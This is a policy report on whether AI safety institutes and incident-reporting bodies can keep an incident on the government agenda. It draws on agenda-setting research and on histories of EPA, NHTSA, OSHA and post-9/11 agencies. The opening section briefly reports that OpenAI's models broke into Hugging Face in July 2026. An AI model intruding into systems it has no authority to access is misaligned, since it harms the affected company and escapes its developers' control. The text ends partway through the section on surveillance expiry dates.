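# Can existing AI institutions keep an incident on the political agenda?

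## What happens to a problem after the headlines fade?

Agenda setting is the process by which some problems get a government's attention while others, often just as serious, do not. Political scientists who study it pay particular attention to focusing events, such as oil spills, plane crashes and riots. A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm or near miss that draws public and political attention to a problem. It can open a policy window, a short period in which legislators are unusually likely to adopt a new law or programme. Once the window closes, the problem passes to whatever standing bodies exist to deal with it. These are public organisations whose staff and duties continue from one incident to the next.

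Several standing bodies deal with AI. AI safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are government technical offices that test advanced models. The EU AI Office supervises "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the EU AI Act's class for the most capable general models. Other offices receive incident reports. The AI Act requires companies to report a "serious incident". California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois require frontier developers (companies that train models above a set amount of computation) to report a "critical safety incident". In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in made it a practical question whether any of these bodies could hold lawmakers' attention for long. The most helpful research on this question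 is older, and nearly all of it is American.

### The issue-attention cycle

By the early 1970s, Americans had become alarmed about pollution within a few years, much faster than the environment had changed. In *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) asked how long the alarm would last. He answered with a general account of how public interest in a problem rises and fades in five stages, which he called the issue-attention cycle.

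In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and is often at its worst, but only some experts and interest groups worry about it. In the second stage, alarmed discovery, a dramatic series of events (Downs's example is the riots in American cities from 1965 to 1967) frightens the public, who also become euphorically confident that society can solve the problem soon. In the third stage, people slowly realise that a solution would take a great deal of money and also sacrifices, because part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit millions of people. For example, cars cause smog, but people like their cars. In the fourth stage, interest declines. Some people lose heart, some find the subject threatening and avoid thinking about it, and others get bored, while a newer problem begins to alarm the public. The last stage, which Downs named the post-problem stage, is a long limbo with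 occasional revivals of interest.

That limbo differs from the problem's original obscurity because governments may have set up new institutions, programmes and policies while interest was high. Downs wrote that these "almost always persist" and often have some effect after the public has moved on. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the Johnson administration had created for its War on Poverty and which was still running programmes in 1972, although poverty had faded as a national issue. Congress replaced the office with a smaller agency within three years of Downs's article and abolished that agency in 1981, but Head Start, the preschool programme that the office began, moved to another department and still runs.

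Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle. These problems tend to hurt a minority, usually less than 15 per cent of the population. They arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they are not exciting in themselves, or no longer are. Riots held the public's attention while television showed them nightly and lost it when the pictures stopped. A computer intrusion that harms one company and produces no pictures seems likely to have a short cycle.

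### Three kinds of attention

Downs wrote mostly about the public. Press attention follows its own cycle, which the environmental scientist Donella Meadows described with some exasperation: reporters discover something "new", exaggerate it, turn to the doubters, then drop the topic until they can discover it again. Meadows had watched environmental coverage go through the full cycle twice. The fade is not always quick, since the excitement after the first Earth Day in 1970 lasted almost a decade. The government agenda is the set of problems that officials and legislators are actively working on, whether or not the public or the press is discussing them. An incident can vanish from the news and still have a team of officials, a hearing date and a draft rule. The government agenda matters most in judging whether AI institutions can keep an incident alive.

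Public interest shapes the government agenda, but only on some topics. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, Signé's (2026) review for the Brookings Institution, describes work by Schiff (2024) on whether attention to AI on social media shapes what Congress takes up. Schiff found that policymakers' attention to AI in general followed the public's. Public discussion of AI's economic side had this influence, but discussion of its ethics did not, even though policymakers' own interest in the ethics was growing.

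A shock does not reliably put a problem before legislators. The most widely used account of policy windows, published by John Kingdon in 1984, describes three parallel streams: recognised problems, worked-out proposals, and political conditions such as elections and the public mood. A window opens when the streams meet, and a crisis can help bring them together. According to Signé, the political scientist Thomas Birkland later found that focusing events do not open windows automatically. Much depends on whether the public already cares about the field, whether the event's causes and harms are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to use it. Later scholars distinguished two windows. An "agenda window" produces a proposal or commitment, and a "decision window", with its own bargaining and veto points, determines whether legislators adopt it. A problem can therefore reach the agenda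 without legislators acting on it, so the months after the first burst of activity are as important as the burst itself.

### A test of Downs against fifty years of records

Downs offered an impression but no measurements, which Peters and Hogwood (1985) tried to supply in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*. They also noticed that he had not made clear whether the public realises the cost before or after the government responds. The order matters because if the government has already set up an agency by the time the public becomes disillusioned, the early enthusiasm has produced staff and a budget, which do not disappear on their own.

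They measured government attention by counting changes to federal organisations. From the *United States Government Manual* they collected all 2,071 recorded creations, replacements and abolitions between March 1933 and July 1982, and sorted them by policy area and decade. They reasoned that such changes usually need a law or something similar, so each one shows that somebody in power was dealing with the subject at the time. Budgets are a poorer measure, since spending can grow merely because more people qualify for a benefit.

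Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, and the peaks fell at different times: public works in the 1930s, defence in the 1940s, welfare and transportation in the 1960s, energy and health in the 1970s. Changes were most concentrated in environmental policy, where two thirds came in the 1970s and the rest in the 1960s. After a peak, much of the activity was replacing organisations the government had set up in haste. In commerce, replacements made up 38 per cent of events in the 1930s and 76 per cent in the 1940s.

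Peters and Hogwood reported that activity in defence, international affairs, welfare, education and transportation was on average 66 per cent greater after the peak decade than before it, which is their most relevant finding for the idea that institutions outlast interest. The figure is less reliable than it looks, because their own counts place education's peak in the 1970s, with no later data to compare. Their decades also differ in length, with "the 1930s" covering less than seven years and "the 1970s" twelve and a half. Dividing their counts by the years covered gives a more mixed result for the five areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s.

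| Policy area | Peak decade | Changes per year before the peak decade | Changes per year after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 1940s | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| International affairs | 1940s | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Housing and urban affairs | 1940s | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Welfare | 1960s | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Transportation | 1960s | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Three areas settled at a higher level than before, and two did not. The Cold War surely explains part of the rise in defence. The environment, the case Downs wrote about, peaked too late for the comparison.

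Peters and Hogwood then compared the organisational peaks with public opinion, using 79 Gallup polls taken between 1935 and 1981 that asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Twelve policy areas came up often enough to compare. Organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of them, and in the following decade in four, including the environment. Welfare was the only area where organisational activity peaked first. So officials seem to follow the public, sometimes with a long lag, and much of the government's work on a problem happens after public concern has peaked. Peters and Hogwood called these results tentative, because decades are a coarse unit and concerns about war and the economy displace other answers in such polls.

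The measure also misses work that agencies do without reorganising, as they partly conceded. The Army Corps of Engineers changed its whole approach to the environment without much change in its structure, so the shift doesn't appear in a count of reorganisations. An agency that inspects factories every week for thirty years is counted only once, when it is created. The study is good evidence that governments return to a problem after public attention peaks, but much weaker evidence about what agencies do in between.

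### What a surge of attention leaves behind

In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones examine the same pattern in institutions. They argue that American policy alternates between long stable periods and short bursts of change. These bursts reinforce themselves, largely without anyone changing their mind, because politicians have limited time and prefer to spend it on causes that might succeed. When a school shooting or a prominent technical study changes their estimate of what their colleagues will do, many of them act at once on a subject that had been stuck for years.

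Legislators create, abolish or redesign institutions when public attention is high, and these changes stay in place after it fades. They determine who takes part in later decisions and what kinds of information officials must consider. Staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), founded in 1970, look at an issue differently from staff at the Small Business Administration. Baumgartner and Jones suggest that these institutional arrangements "may be the most important legacies of agenda access". On this view, the few months after a shock matter chiefly because legislators then make design choices that officials may work within for decades.

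In Baumgartner and Jones's account, legislators usually give a new institution a mandate for only one side of a many-sided problem, and there may be nobody to raise the other sides until the next burst of attention. An established institution can even help keep a subject off the agenda. Baumgartner and Jones call a small circle of officials and interested parties who control a field and the way people talk about it a "policy monopoly". Nuclear power had one for years, while public discussion focused on the promise of very cheap electricity. Policy shifted once rival agencies and politicians forced their way in. An AI office's survival would therefore be weak evidence that anyone in it is still pressing the awkward questions.

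Renewed attention can also put a policy at risk. *How long do policy changes matter*, a summary of research on referendums, describes policy changes as very persistent, but somewhat less so when the policy was likely to attract more interest after the vote. The effect was modest, but it suggests that a measure's supporters sometimes do better when it gets less attention.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

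*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways that legislators monitor the agencies they created. In police patrol oversight, legislators and their staff routinely look for problems themselves. They do this by reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, making field observations and holding hearings, according to a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare. This method is direct but expensive. In fire alarm oversight, legislators set up procedures that let citizens and interest groups watch an agency for them, then wait for complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz thought that members of Congress who want re-election would prefer fire alarms, because the complaints come from people whose votes and support they need. A Congress that appears to be neglecting its agencies may therefore be relying on others to report problems.

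In *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, Bawn (1994) identifies a flaw in the method. The people who raise the alarm are those whom the agency's decisions affect, so legislators cannot simply believe them. A complaint is more credible if it took money or effort to make, if the group would suffer for lying, or if legislators know that the group shares their goals. Organised interests have the expertise to understand what an agency is doing and a reputation to protect. Unorganised ones must first find out what it is doing, which could take considerable effort on AI because an outsider may not know that an incident has happened. Hall and Miler (2008) also point out that even well-designed procedures sometimes fail unless individual legislators choose to intervene.

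Routine checking is not certain to work either. Ban and Hill (2025), in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, measured the effect of hearings on improper payments, meaning federal money that agencies paid out wrongly or in the wrong amount. This is a favourable test because both parties want fewer of them. After officials testified about the problem, their agencies' error rates fell in later years, but only by about a tenth of the one-point annual drop that the White House budget office has described as a success. The recorded rate rose in the year of the hearing, probably because officials had begun to look harder for errors. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, considers oversight a substantial influence on agencies that scholars have underrated. This dispute matters less for the government agenda than for control of the bureaucracy, because a hearing that barely changes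 an error rate still makes officials prepare testimony and legislators listen to it.

### Five channels

Political scientists have no agreed list of the ways a standing body keeps a problem on the government agenda. To make such bodies easier to compare, this report groups the mechanisms in the literature into five channels: a regular flow of new facts; deadlines that force a decision; investigations with tracked recommendations; enforcement cases and lawsuits; and staff, money and organised supporters that outlast the event. None of the scholars above proposed this grouping.

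Improper payments show that a regular supply of new facts can keep a problem on the agenda for two decades without solving it. Few voters have ever protested about the issue, but agencies audit a sample of their payments and report an error rate each fiscal year. Improper payments for 2022 totalled $247 billion. Over two decades of such reports, Congress has passed five statutes on the subject and held scores of hearings, as Ban and Hill record. Yet the average error rate rose from 4.0 per cent in 2005 to 5.9 per cent in 2021.

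An action-forcing provision is a legal deadline, expiry date or required report that makes officials return to a subject whether or not the public is interested. The US federal budget is a familiar example. Much of the government's funding lapses at the end of September, and if Congress has not voted more, offices close. The deadline is effective because missing it carries a penalty, so a required report that can be late without consequence is much less effective.

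Plane crash investigations are an example of the third channel. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates a crash, publishes a probable cause and makes recommendations to regulators, airlines and manufacturers. These are tracked recommendations, which means the board records and publishes whether each recipient has responded acceptably. If a regulator ignores one, the entry stays open, and a journalist or senator can find it years later. An investigation also gives a clear account of what caused the harm, which Birkland found matters to whether an event opens a window at all.

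Legal cases continue on their own schedule after the public loses interest. Filings fall due, lawyers obtain internal documents, judges set trial dates, and each step can bring the subject back to officials' attention. In the American tobacco litigation of the 1990s, Mississippi's attorney general tried new legal theories, other states copied them, and the settlement cost the industry hundreds of billions of dollars and ended cigarette advertising on billboards. Baumgartner and Jones cite it as a large national change that grew out of a local decision. But the litigation needed an official with the power to sue, and a body without enforcement powers has to rely on someone else to bring a case.

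The fifth channel is the slowest to build. Medicare, the health insurance programme that Congress created for older Americans in 1965, now has tens of millions of beneficiaries, and many hospitals and doctors depend on its payments. These groups object immediately when a politician proposes cuts. Peters and Hogwood explain that once an agency exists, its professional staff have jobs and standards to defend, and its clients have benefits to lose and often a legal right to be consulted. Safety agencies have more difficulty finding such clients, since people who were spared an accident do not know that they were. In AI policy, the best-organised groups may well be the companies under supervision. Khanal and colleagues (2025), whose work Signé reviews, describe large technology firms as "super policy entrepreneurs" that can shape which problems get noticed, which solutions look essential and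 where lobbying and research money goes.

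## How did the agencies of 1970 keep pollution and safety on the agenda?

In January 1969 an offshore oil well blew out near Santa Barbara, California. Oil coated miles of beach, and television crews filmed dying seabirds. That June, oil and industrial waste on the Cuyahoga River in Cleveland caught fire and burned for about half an hour. On 22 April 1970 around 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day.

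In 1970 President Nixon and Congress approved four new permanent bodies, though not all of them in response to these events. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a small White House office, advises the president. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates pollution. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces, came about more because of trade unions than because of Earth Day. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety rules for vehicles, replaced a bureau created in 1967.

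### How far public concern fell

In 1965 Gallup showed Americans a list of ten national problems and asked which three the government should attend to most. Only 17 per cent chose air and water pollution. Just after Earth Day in 1970, 53 per cent did, which put pollution second, behind crime. In *Environment an Enduring Concern*, the Washington research institute Resources for the Future reviewed a decade of polls. It found that mentions of pollution dropped sharply after 1970 in Harris polls that asked people to name the country's biggest problems in their own words. By 1977 most people named prices and unemployment. Apart from occasional oil spills, the environment had not been prominent in the news since 1972.

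When polls asked about pollution directly, however, the share of Americans who called air pollution "very serious" rose from 34 per cent in 1973 to 66 per cent in late 1976, and the figures for water pollution rose almost as much. In 1977, 47 per cent thought the government spent too little on the environment, and 11 per cent thought it spent too much. But in another 1977 poll, a plurality would have accepted laxer air pollution laws in return for more coal.

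Pollution stopped being the public's top concern, but people still wanted something done about it. Their interest faded less than Downs had expected, which helped the new agencies. An institution would have a harder time if the public had turned against its subject or had never cared about it.

### Annual reports and impact statements

The National Environmental Policy Act, which Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, created the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) and required an annual report to Congress on the state of the environment. The first report, in August 1970, included a chapter on how human activity might be changing the climate, many years before Congress did much about climate change. Nobody had to respond to the reports. A 1995 law to reduce paperwork ended the requirement, along with hundreds of others, from 2000, and the 1997 edition was the last.

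Environmental impact statements, which the same Act introduced, were much harder to ignore. A federal agency must publish a detailed account of the likely effects and the alternatives before it builds, funds or licenses a project that would significantly affect the environment. The Act does not forbid harmful projects, but it had force because the courts enforced it. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about a nuclear power plant at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, that judges could hold agencies strictly to the procedure. Agencies were soon filing more than a thousand statements a year, each with its own draft, comment period and possible lawsuit.

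The Trans-Alaska oil pipeline shows what the requirement for environmental impact statements could and could not do. In April 1970, environmental groups won a court order that stopped the project, largely because the government had not prepared a proper statement. The Interior Department published one, several volumes long, in 1972. Litigation continued until November 1973, when Congress passed a law that declared the statement sufficient and let construction go ahead. Vice President Agnew had broken a tie in the Senate on the key amendment. The requirement kept the pipeline before officials for more than three years and made senators vote on it, but it did not stop Congress from approving the pipeline during an oil crisis.

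### Recalls and inspections

Defect investigations are NHTSA's most regular source of new work. Its staff collect complaints from drivers and look for patterns. If they find one, they open a preliminary evaluation, then an engineering analysis with more testing. After that, they can ask the manufacturer for a recall or order one. Since 1974, the manufacturer has had to repair the defect free of charge. The staff keep a public file of each stage, so a reporter or a lawyer can see that an investigation is open and ask why it has not finished.

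Journalists sometimes notice a problem before the agency does. In 1977 the magazine *Mother Jones* published an exposé of the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture when another vehicle hit it from behind. NHTSA opened an investigation, ran crash tests and announced the next year that it had initially found the car defective, and Ford recalled 1.5 million cars. The investigation turned an article that might have caused a month of outrage into an official case that Ford had to answer. In 2000, after a series of fatal Firestone tyre failures, Congress required manufacturers to send NHTSA regular data on deaths, injuries and complaints, so that the agency would rely less on journalists.

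OSHA could also act on a new danger without a new law. In January 1974 the chemical company B.F. Goodrich disclosed that workers at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of a rare liver cancer. They had worked with vinyl chloride, the raw material for a common plastic. OSHA issued an emergency exposure limit in April and a permanent one in October. Congress also considered OSHA's budget every year, which did not always help the agency. In 1976 farm-state legislators used the spending bill to stop OSHA from enforcing its rules on small farms, and Congress has renewed the restriction ever since.

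### The car deadline, 1970 to 1977

The best-documented action-forcing provision from this period is the Clean Air Act's deadline for cleaner cars. Nixon signed the Act on the last day of 1970. It required new cars to emit 90 per cent less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide than 1970 cars by the 1975 model year, and 90 per cent less nitrogen oxides than 1971 cars by 1976. The final limits, in grams per mile, were 0.41 for hydrocarbons, 3.4 for carbon monoxide and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides. American carmakers could not yet build such a car. Legislators knew this and set the deadline to make them invent one, an approach lawyers call technology forcing.

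*The Making of the Clean Air Act* (Daniels et al., 2020) describes how two Senate aides, Leon Billings and Thomas Jorling, went through the draft replacing "may" with "shall". Jorling later explained that "discretion always meant either delay or non-performance". House negotiators wanted to allow carmakers unlimited extensions. Senator Edmund Muskie, who led for the Senate, would accept only one extra year, and only if the industry could prove that the necessary technology did not exist. Carmakers that did nothing would soon have no new cars they could legally sell, so any that wanted more time had to ask publicly and produce evidence.

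Carmakers asked in 1972 for another year to meet the emission limits, and in May William Ruckelshaus, EPA's first Administrator, refused. The three big carmakers and the truck maker International Harvester went to court. Judge Leventhal's opinion in *International Harvester Company* sent the matter back to EPA in February 1973, and that April Ruckelshaus granted the extra year but set interim limits. EPA estimated that these would take California two thirds of the way to the final standard and the rest of the country halfway. *Time* magazine reported objections from both sides. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader called the decision "capitulation", while General Motors' chairman was "dismayed" that the interim limits were so strict. EPA later postponed the nitrogen oxide limit by a year as well.

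After the Arab oil embargo, Congress wrote a further year's delay into the *Energy Supply and Environmental Coordination Act of 1974*. *Coal Conversion and Air Pollution*, a legal commentary on that law, traced the delay to a "hurried" national reaction to the energy crisis.

In early 1975 the companies asked for another one-year delay. Russell Train, who had moved from CEQ to run EPA, held several weeks of hearings. According to an article in *Science*, which Muskie placed in the *Congressional Record* (1975), the industry used the hearings to argue for a five-year freeze. President Ford had already offered a similar deal in return for better fuel economy. City officials complained of a double standard, because cities had to meet their own timetables for clean air. The article also noted that General Motors had in 1973 dismissed putting catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, in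 its 1975 models, but by 1975 they were in 85 per cent of its cars.

EPA's hearings produced information as well as argument. A 1969 antitrust settlement barred the carmakers from sharing research on emission controls, and Vinsel, in *Establishing the State of the Art*, says this left an information vacuum. Between 1972 and 1975 the agency did its own technical assessments to decide whether the companies could meet the standard. The 1975 hearings also made a political issue of evidence that converters turned some of the sulphur in petrol into sulphuric acid, and this strengthened the case for delay.

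The White House could not stay out of the dispute over car emission limits. Four days before the decision, an aide warned Ford in *Train's Auto Emission Announcement* (Duval, 1975) that Train would not tell the president's staff what he planned, although EPA officials had briefed selected reporters. Train then granted the one-year delay. A later memo in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library advised Ford that he would probably have to take a public position to influence the outcome. In June, during a recession and an oil shortage, the Energy Resources Council (1975), a White House body, published the case for freezing the limits, including the one on carbon monoxide, until 1981.

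Congress nearly passed a further extension in 1976, but opponents of the bill, with the car industry's support, filibustered it on the last day of the session. The industry then needed a new law before production of 1978 models started in late summer 1977, or its factories would have to stop. Companies and the car workers' union lobbied hard, the House and Senate passed rival timetables, and negotiators took three weeks to break the deadlock, according to *The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977* (1977), a commentary in the *Environmental Law Reporter*.

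| Date | Decision | Model year for final hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits | Model year for final nitrogen oxide limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1970 | Congress sets the deadline | 1975 | 1976 |
| May 1972 | EPA refuses a delay | 1975 | 1976 |
| 1973 | EPA grants a year | 1976 | 1977 |
| June 1974 | Congress adds a year | 1977 | 1978 |
| March 1975 | EPA grants a year | 1978 | 1978 |
| August 1977 | Congress rewrites the timetable | 1980 for hydrocarbons, 1981 for carbon monoxide | 1981, at 1.0 gram instead of 0.4 |

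The deadline was not met, and even the 1977 dates slipped. *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, by MECA, a trade association for makers of emission controls, puts full compliance on carbon monoxide in 1983. But the deadline was very effective at keeping car emissions on the government's agenda. They came up for decision at EPA or in Congress every year from 1972 to 1977, long after pollution had dropped out of the headlines. Cars also became cleaner. The Energy Resources Council, while arguing against tighter limits, acknowledged that 1975 models emitted 83 per cent less hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide than cars built before 1968.

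The whole Act took up a lot of legislators' time. Kramer (1978), in *The 1977 Clean Air Act Amendments*, quotes Muskie's estimate of more than 60 days of oversight hearings. Preparing the 1977 law took another 18 days of hearings and 58 days of drafting sessions, and involved 138 witnesses.

Reopening a law also gives its opponents a chance to weaken it. The 1977 amendments restricted some unpopular controls on traffic and land use. They also extended the deadline for healthy air in cities from 1975 to 1982, and to 1987 in the worst cases. By August 1975 EPA already expected 132 of about 247 air quality regions to miss the standard for soot and dust. Enforcing the 1975 deadline could have meant closing factories and power stations, which Congress was never likely to allow, and a penalty that drastic can lose its credibility if everybody knows legislators will cancel it.

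### Suing the agency

While drafting the Act, Jorling and the senators discussed what would happen if Congress told EPA that it "shall" do something and EPA did not. Their answer was the citizen suit, which let anyone sue a polluter that broke an emission limit, or sue EPA's Administrator for failing to carry out a mandatory duty.

Environmental groups soon used the Clean Air Act against the agency, and one lawsuit gave officials five years of work. In 1972 the Sierra Club, relying on the words "protect and enhance" in the Act's statement of purpose, persuaded a judge that EPA could not approve state plans that let clean air get dirtier. The Supreme Court split four to four the next year, which left the ruling in place. EPA issued rules in 1974, and Congress wrote a version of them into law in 1977.

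The Natural Resources Defense Council, a group of environmental lawyers, also sued EPA over lead. EPA had concluded that lead in the air was dangerous but argued that it did not have to set a national limit. In 1976 an appeals court ruled that it had to, and the agency proposed one. Groups could sue cities too. In EPA's *Train Hails Court Decision on Transportation Controls* (1977), Train welcomed an order that made New York City carry out its plan to reduce traffic pollution. Friends of the Earth and others had brought the case, and EPA had joined later.

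Lawsuits also gave officials political cover. A judge threatened Ruckelshaus with contempt of court unless EPA imposed traffic controls on Los Angeles. When he announced a plan to take 80 per cent of the city's cars off the road, a reporter asked whether it was a joke. Ruckelshaus replied that the law and a judge required it. He told Daniels and colleagues that he had expected the plan's absurdity to bring relief from the requirement, which it did.

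### Anne Gorsuch's EPA, 1981 to 1983

All of this happened under Administrators who more or less wanted EPA to succeed. Anne Gorsuch, whom President Reagan put in charge in May 1981, thought the agency was too big and over-regulated business. Its budget fell by 22 per cent during her 22 months there, and it filed fewer cases against polluters. Accounts of the staff cuts differ. Mother Jones (2018) reports that 3,200 jobs had gone by September 1981, which would be about a quarter of the roughly 13,000 staff it had in 1980. The Daily Climate's *Profiles in Scourges* gives a cut of nearly 20 per cent in under two years, which is closer to EPA's own workforce counts.

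The reaction came from Congress and the press. House committees suspected that officials were going easy on companies under Superfund, the programme Congress had created in 1980 to clean up abandoned toxic dumps, and demanded the enforcement files. Gorsuch withheld some of them on Reagan's instructions, and in December 1982 the House voted 259 to 105 to hold her in contempt. That same month, tests confirmed that the town of Times Beach, Missouri, was contaminated with dioxin, a highly toxic chemical. WBUR's *Contempt* (2022), a podcast episode on the affair, describes the timing as disastrous for EPA's leaders, who were already accused of purging their enemies at the agency. Reagan fired Rita Lavelle, the head of Superfund, who later went to prison for lying to Congress. A *New York Times* editorial accused Gorsuch of wrecking one of the government's most capable agencies.

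Gorsuch resigned in March 1983. Her resignation letter, reproduced by the American Presidency Project, still lists "a real reduction in our operating budget" among the achievements. Reagan brought back Ruckelshaus, and by the end of the decade EPA had more staff than in 1980.

Congress also changed how it wrote deadlines. In 1984 it ordered EPA to set treatment rules for hazardous waste by fixed dates. If the agency missed a date, burying the waste that rule was meant to cover would automatically become illegal. Lawyers call such clauses "hammers". They gave industry, which would normally welcome a slow regulator, a reason to want EPA to finish on time.

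For two years, then, EPA's leaders did not want to keep pollution on the agenda, and other people kept it there. The agency still mattered because it had legal duties and kept files, so its neglect left evidence that Congress could subpoena.

### How much of this was the agencies' doing?

Environmental groups, judges and new disasters arguably did the work for which the agencies get credit. The case for crediting the judges is strong. In 1976 Judge Malcolm Wilkey wrote in a dissent that his own court, more than Congress or EPA, had been the "prime mover" behind the Clean Air Act. EPA was the defendant in the lawsuits over clean-air areas and lead, and it would have done less if it had not been sued.

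Disasters are a weaker explanation, at least for the 1970s. The fight over car emissions was most intense between 1973 and 1977, when the environment got little prominent coverage. The oil embargo, the biggest shock of those years, helped opponents of the limits. Disasters do seem to explain several of the agencies' new powers. Superfund followed the discovery of buried chemicals under homes at Love Canal, New York, and Times Beach added to the pressure that led Gorsuch to resign. But disasters don't explain why Congress repeatedly returned to the same tailpipe limits.

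Under the earlier federal law, enforcement rested with the states, and Kramer suggests that there was little of it. The 1970 Act set the deadlines and duties that made lawsuits possible, and EPA supplied much of the evidence. The case over lead, for example, depended on the agency's own finding that lead was harmful. The statute seems to deserve most of the credit. EPA did the technical work, held the hearings and was the organisation that everyone else could sue.

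Individuals also made a difference. In early 1974 the Nixon White House drew up thirteen amendments to weaken the Clean Air Act. Train told the *New York Times* that he would fight most of them "to the last wire", and the version that reached Congress was milder. He could do this partly because Muskie still chaired the Senate subcommittee responsible for the Act, as he had when it passed. The environment also divided the parties much less then. *From reflexivity to anti-reflexivity*, a study of climate polarisation, cites a 1974 report that environmentalists in Congress came from both parties, and dates the organised countermovement from the Reagan years.

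### EPA and CEQ in 2025 and 2026

The agencies now face a harder version of the Gorsuch test. The Trump administration asked Congress for $4.16 billion for EPA for fiscal year 2026, 54 per cent less than the year before (EPA, 2025). Congress instead provided about $8.8 billion. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill for fiscal year 2027 that would cut EPA's funding by 20 per cent and its enforcement budget by nearly half, according to *House Committee Passes Spending Bill With Historic Number of Attacks on Environment* by the campaign group Center for Biological Diversity (2026).

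Staff numbers have fallen without any such vote. In July 2025 EPA announced that departures and layoffs would cut its workforce from 16,155 at the start of the year to 12,448, a loss of 23 per cent. It also closed its independent research office and replaced it with one inside the Administrator's office. *EPA's research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says* (Graham, 2026) reports an official's account of political influence on the new office's work. These changes to research may do more damage than the budget fight, because so many of the lawsuits and deadlines of the 1970s relied on EPA's scientists to establish that something was harmful.

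EPA's legal authority is also shrinking, mostly by its own choice. In March 2025 it announced 31 deregulatory actions. *Implications of year 1 Trump Administration policies for Americans' lung health* predicts that many of them will worsen air quality. The most far-reaching concerned the 2009 "endangerment finding", EPA's formal conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health, which was the basis for its climate rules for vehicles. EPA repealed the finding in February 2026, and opponents sued. In May EPA (2026) proposed to delay the latest limits on vehicle pollution by two years, to the 2029 model year. The delay has to go through a public process, as it did in the 1970s, but EPA is now making the case for it that the industry made then.

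CEQ still exists but does less. The Reagan administration cut its staff heavily in the 1980s, and CEQ no longer writes the annual report. In 2025 it withdrew the regulations governing how every federal agency prepared impact statements. The 1970 statute still requires the statements, but in May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies about what the statements contain.

The old duties in the Clean Air Act also remain, and citizens can still sue over them. The response from Congress has changed most since 1983. In 2025 EPA put nearly 150 employees who had signed a letter of dissent on leave and investigated them, and it later fired some and suspended others. Democratic senators demanded that EPA reinstate them (Bogardus, 2026, *Senate Democrats demand EPA rehire dissent letter signers*). But the senators were in the minority and lacked the subpoena power that the House's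 opposition majority had when it held Gorsuch in contempt.

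## How did the bodies set up after 11 September 2001 keep terrorism on the agenda?

On 11 September 2001, 19 al-Qaeda terrorists hijacked four airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people. In October 2001, 46 per cent of Americans told Gallup that terrorism was the country's most important problem. Within a decade only a few per cent did, much as Downs would have predicted, but by then the government had several new standing bodies devoted to terrorism.

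Congress first created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), in November 2001, to take over passenger screening at airports from private contractors. TSA met its one-year deadline to hire tens of thousands of screeners. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) took longer. President Bush at first preferred a small White House office, then proposed a full department in June 2002. Senators argued for months about its employees' union rights, and Bush signed the law that November. May and Workman (2009), in *The Paradox of Agency Issue Attention*, call the creation of DHS the largest federal reorganisation since 1946. DHS merged 22 agencies, including TSA, the Coast Guard, the border services and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which handles disasters.

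Two days later Bush signed another law, which set up the 9/11 Commission to investigate the attacks. It had five Republican and five Democratic members, led by Thomas Kean, a former Republican governor of New Jersey, and Lee Hamilton, a former Democratic congressman. The Commission reported in July 2004 and closed in August. That December, Congress followed its main advice and created a Director of National Intelligence to coordinate the CIA and the other intelligence agencies. In the same act, Congress wrote the National Counterterrorism Center into law, where analysts from those agencies pool what they know about threats.

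### Laws with an expiry date

Six weeks after the attacks, Bush signed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's powers to tap phones and obtain records. Some legislators worried that they were moving too fast, so they made 16 of its provisions expire on 31 December 2005. As the date approached, the American Civil Liberties Union urged Congress in *Final 9/11 Commission Report Does Not Call for Patriot Act Search Powers* (2005) to use the renewal to restore some balance between security and liberty. Senators from both parties blocked a quick renewal. Congress passed two short extensions, then made 14 of the provisions permanent in March 2006. It gave new expiry dates to the other two: roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone, and Section 215, which let investigators demand business records.

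In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an intelligence contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency had been using Section 215 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. President Obama had signed a four-year renewal of the section in 2011. It would expire on 1 June 2015, so defenders of the programme could not simply wait for the outcry to pass. Congress missed the date by a day and then passed a law that ended the bulk collection, nearly two years after the leak. Congress was so divided that it seems unlikely to have acted at that point without the deadline.

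An expiry date has worked less well for a later surveillance power, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Congress passed it in 2008 to let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, and it too needs periodic renewal. Michigan Public (2026) reported the government's claim that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it, which ought to make legislators very reluctant to let it lapse. In April 2026 they extended it by ten days and then by another 45, the second time by 261 votes to 111 in the House, according to The Washington Times (2026). It lapsed for the first time on 12 June.

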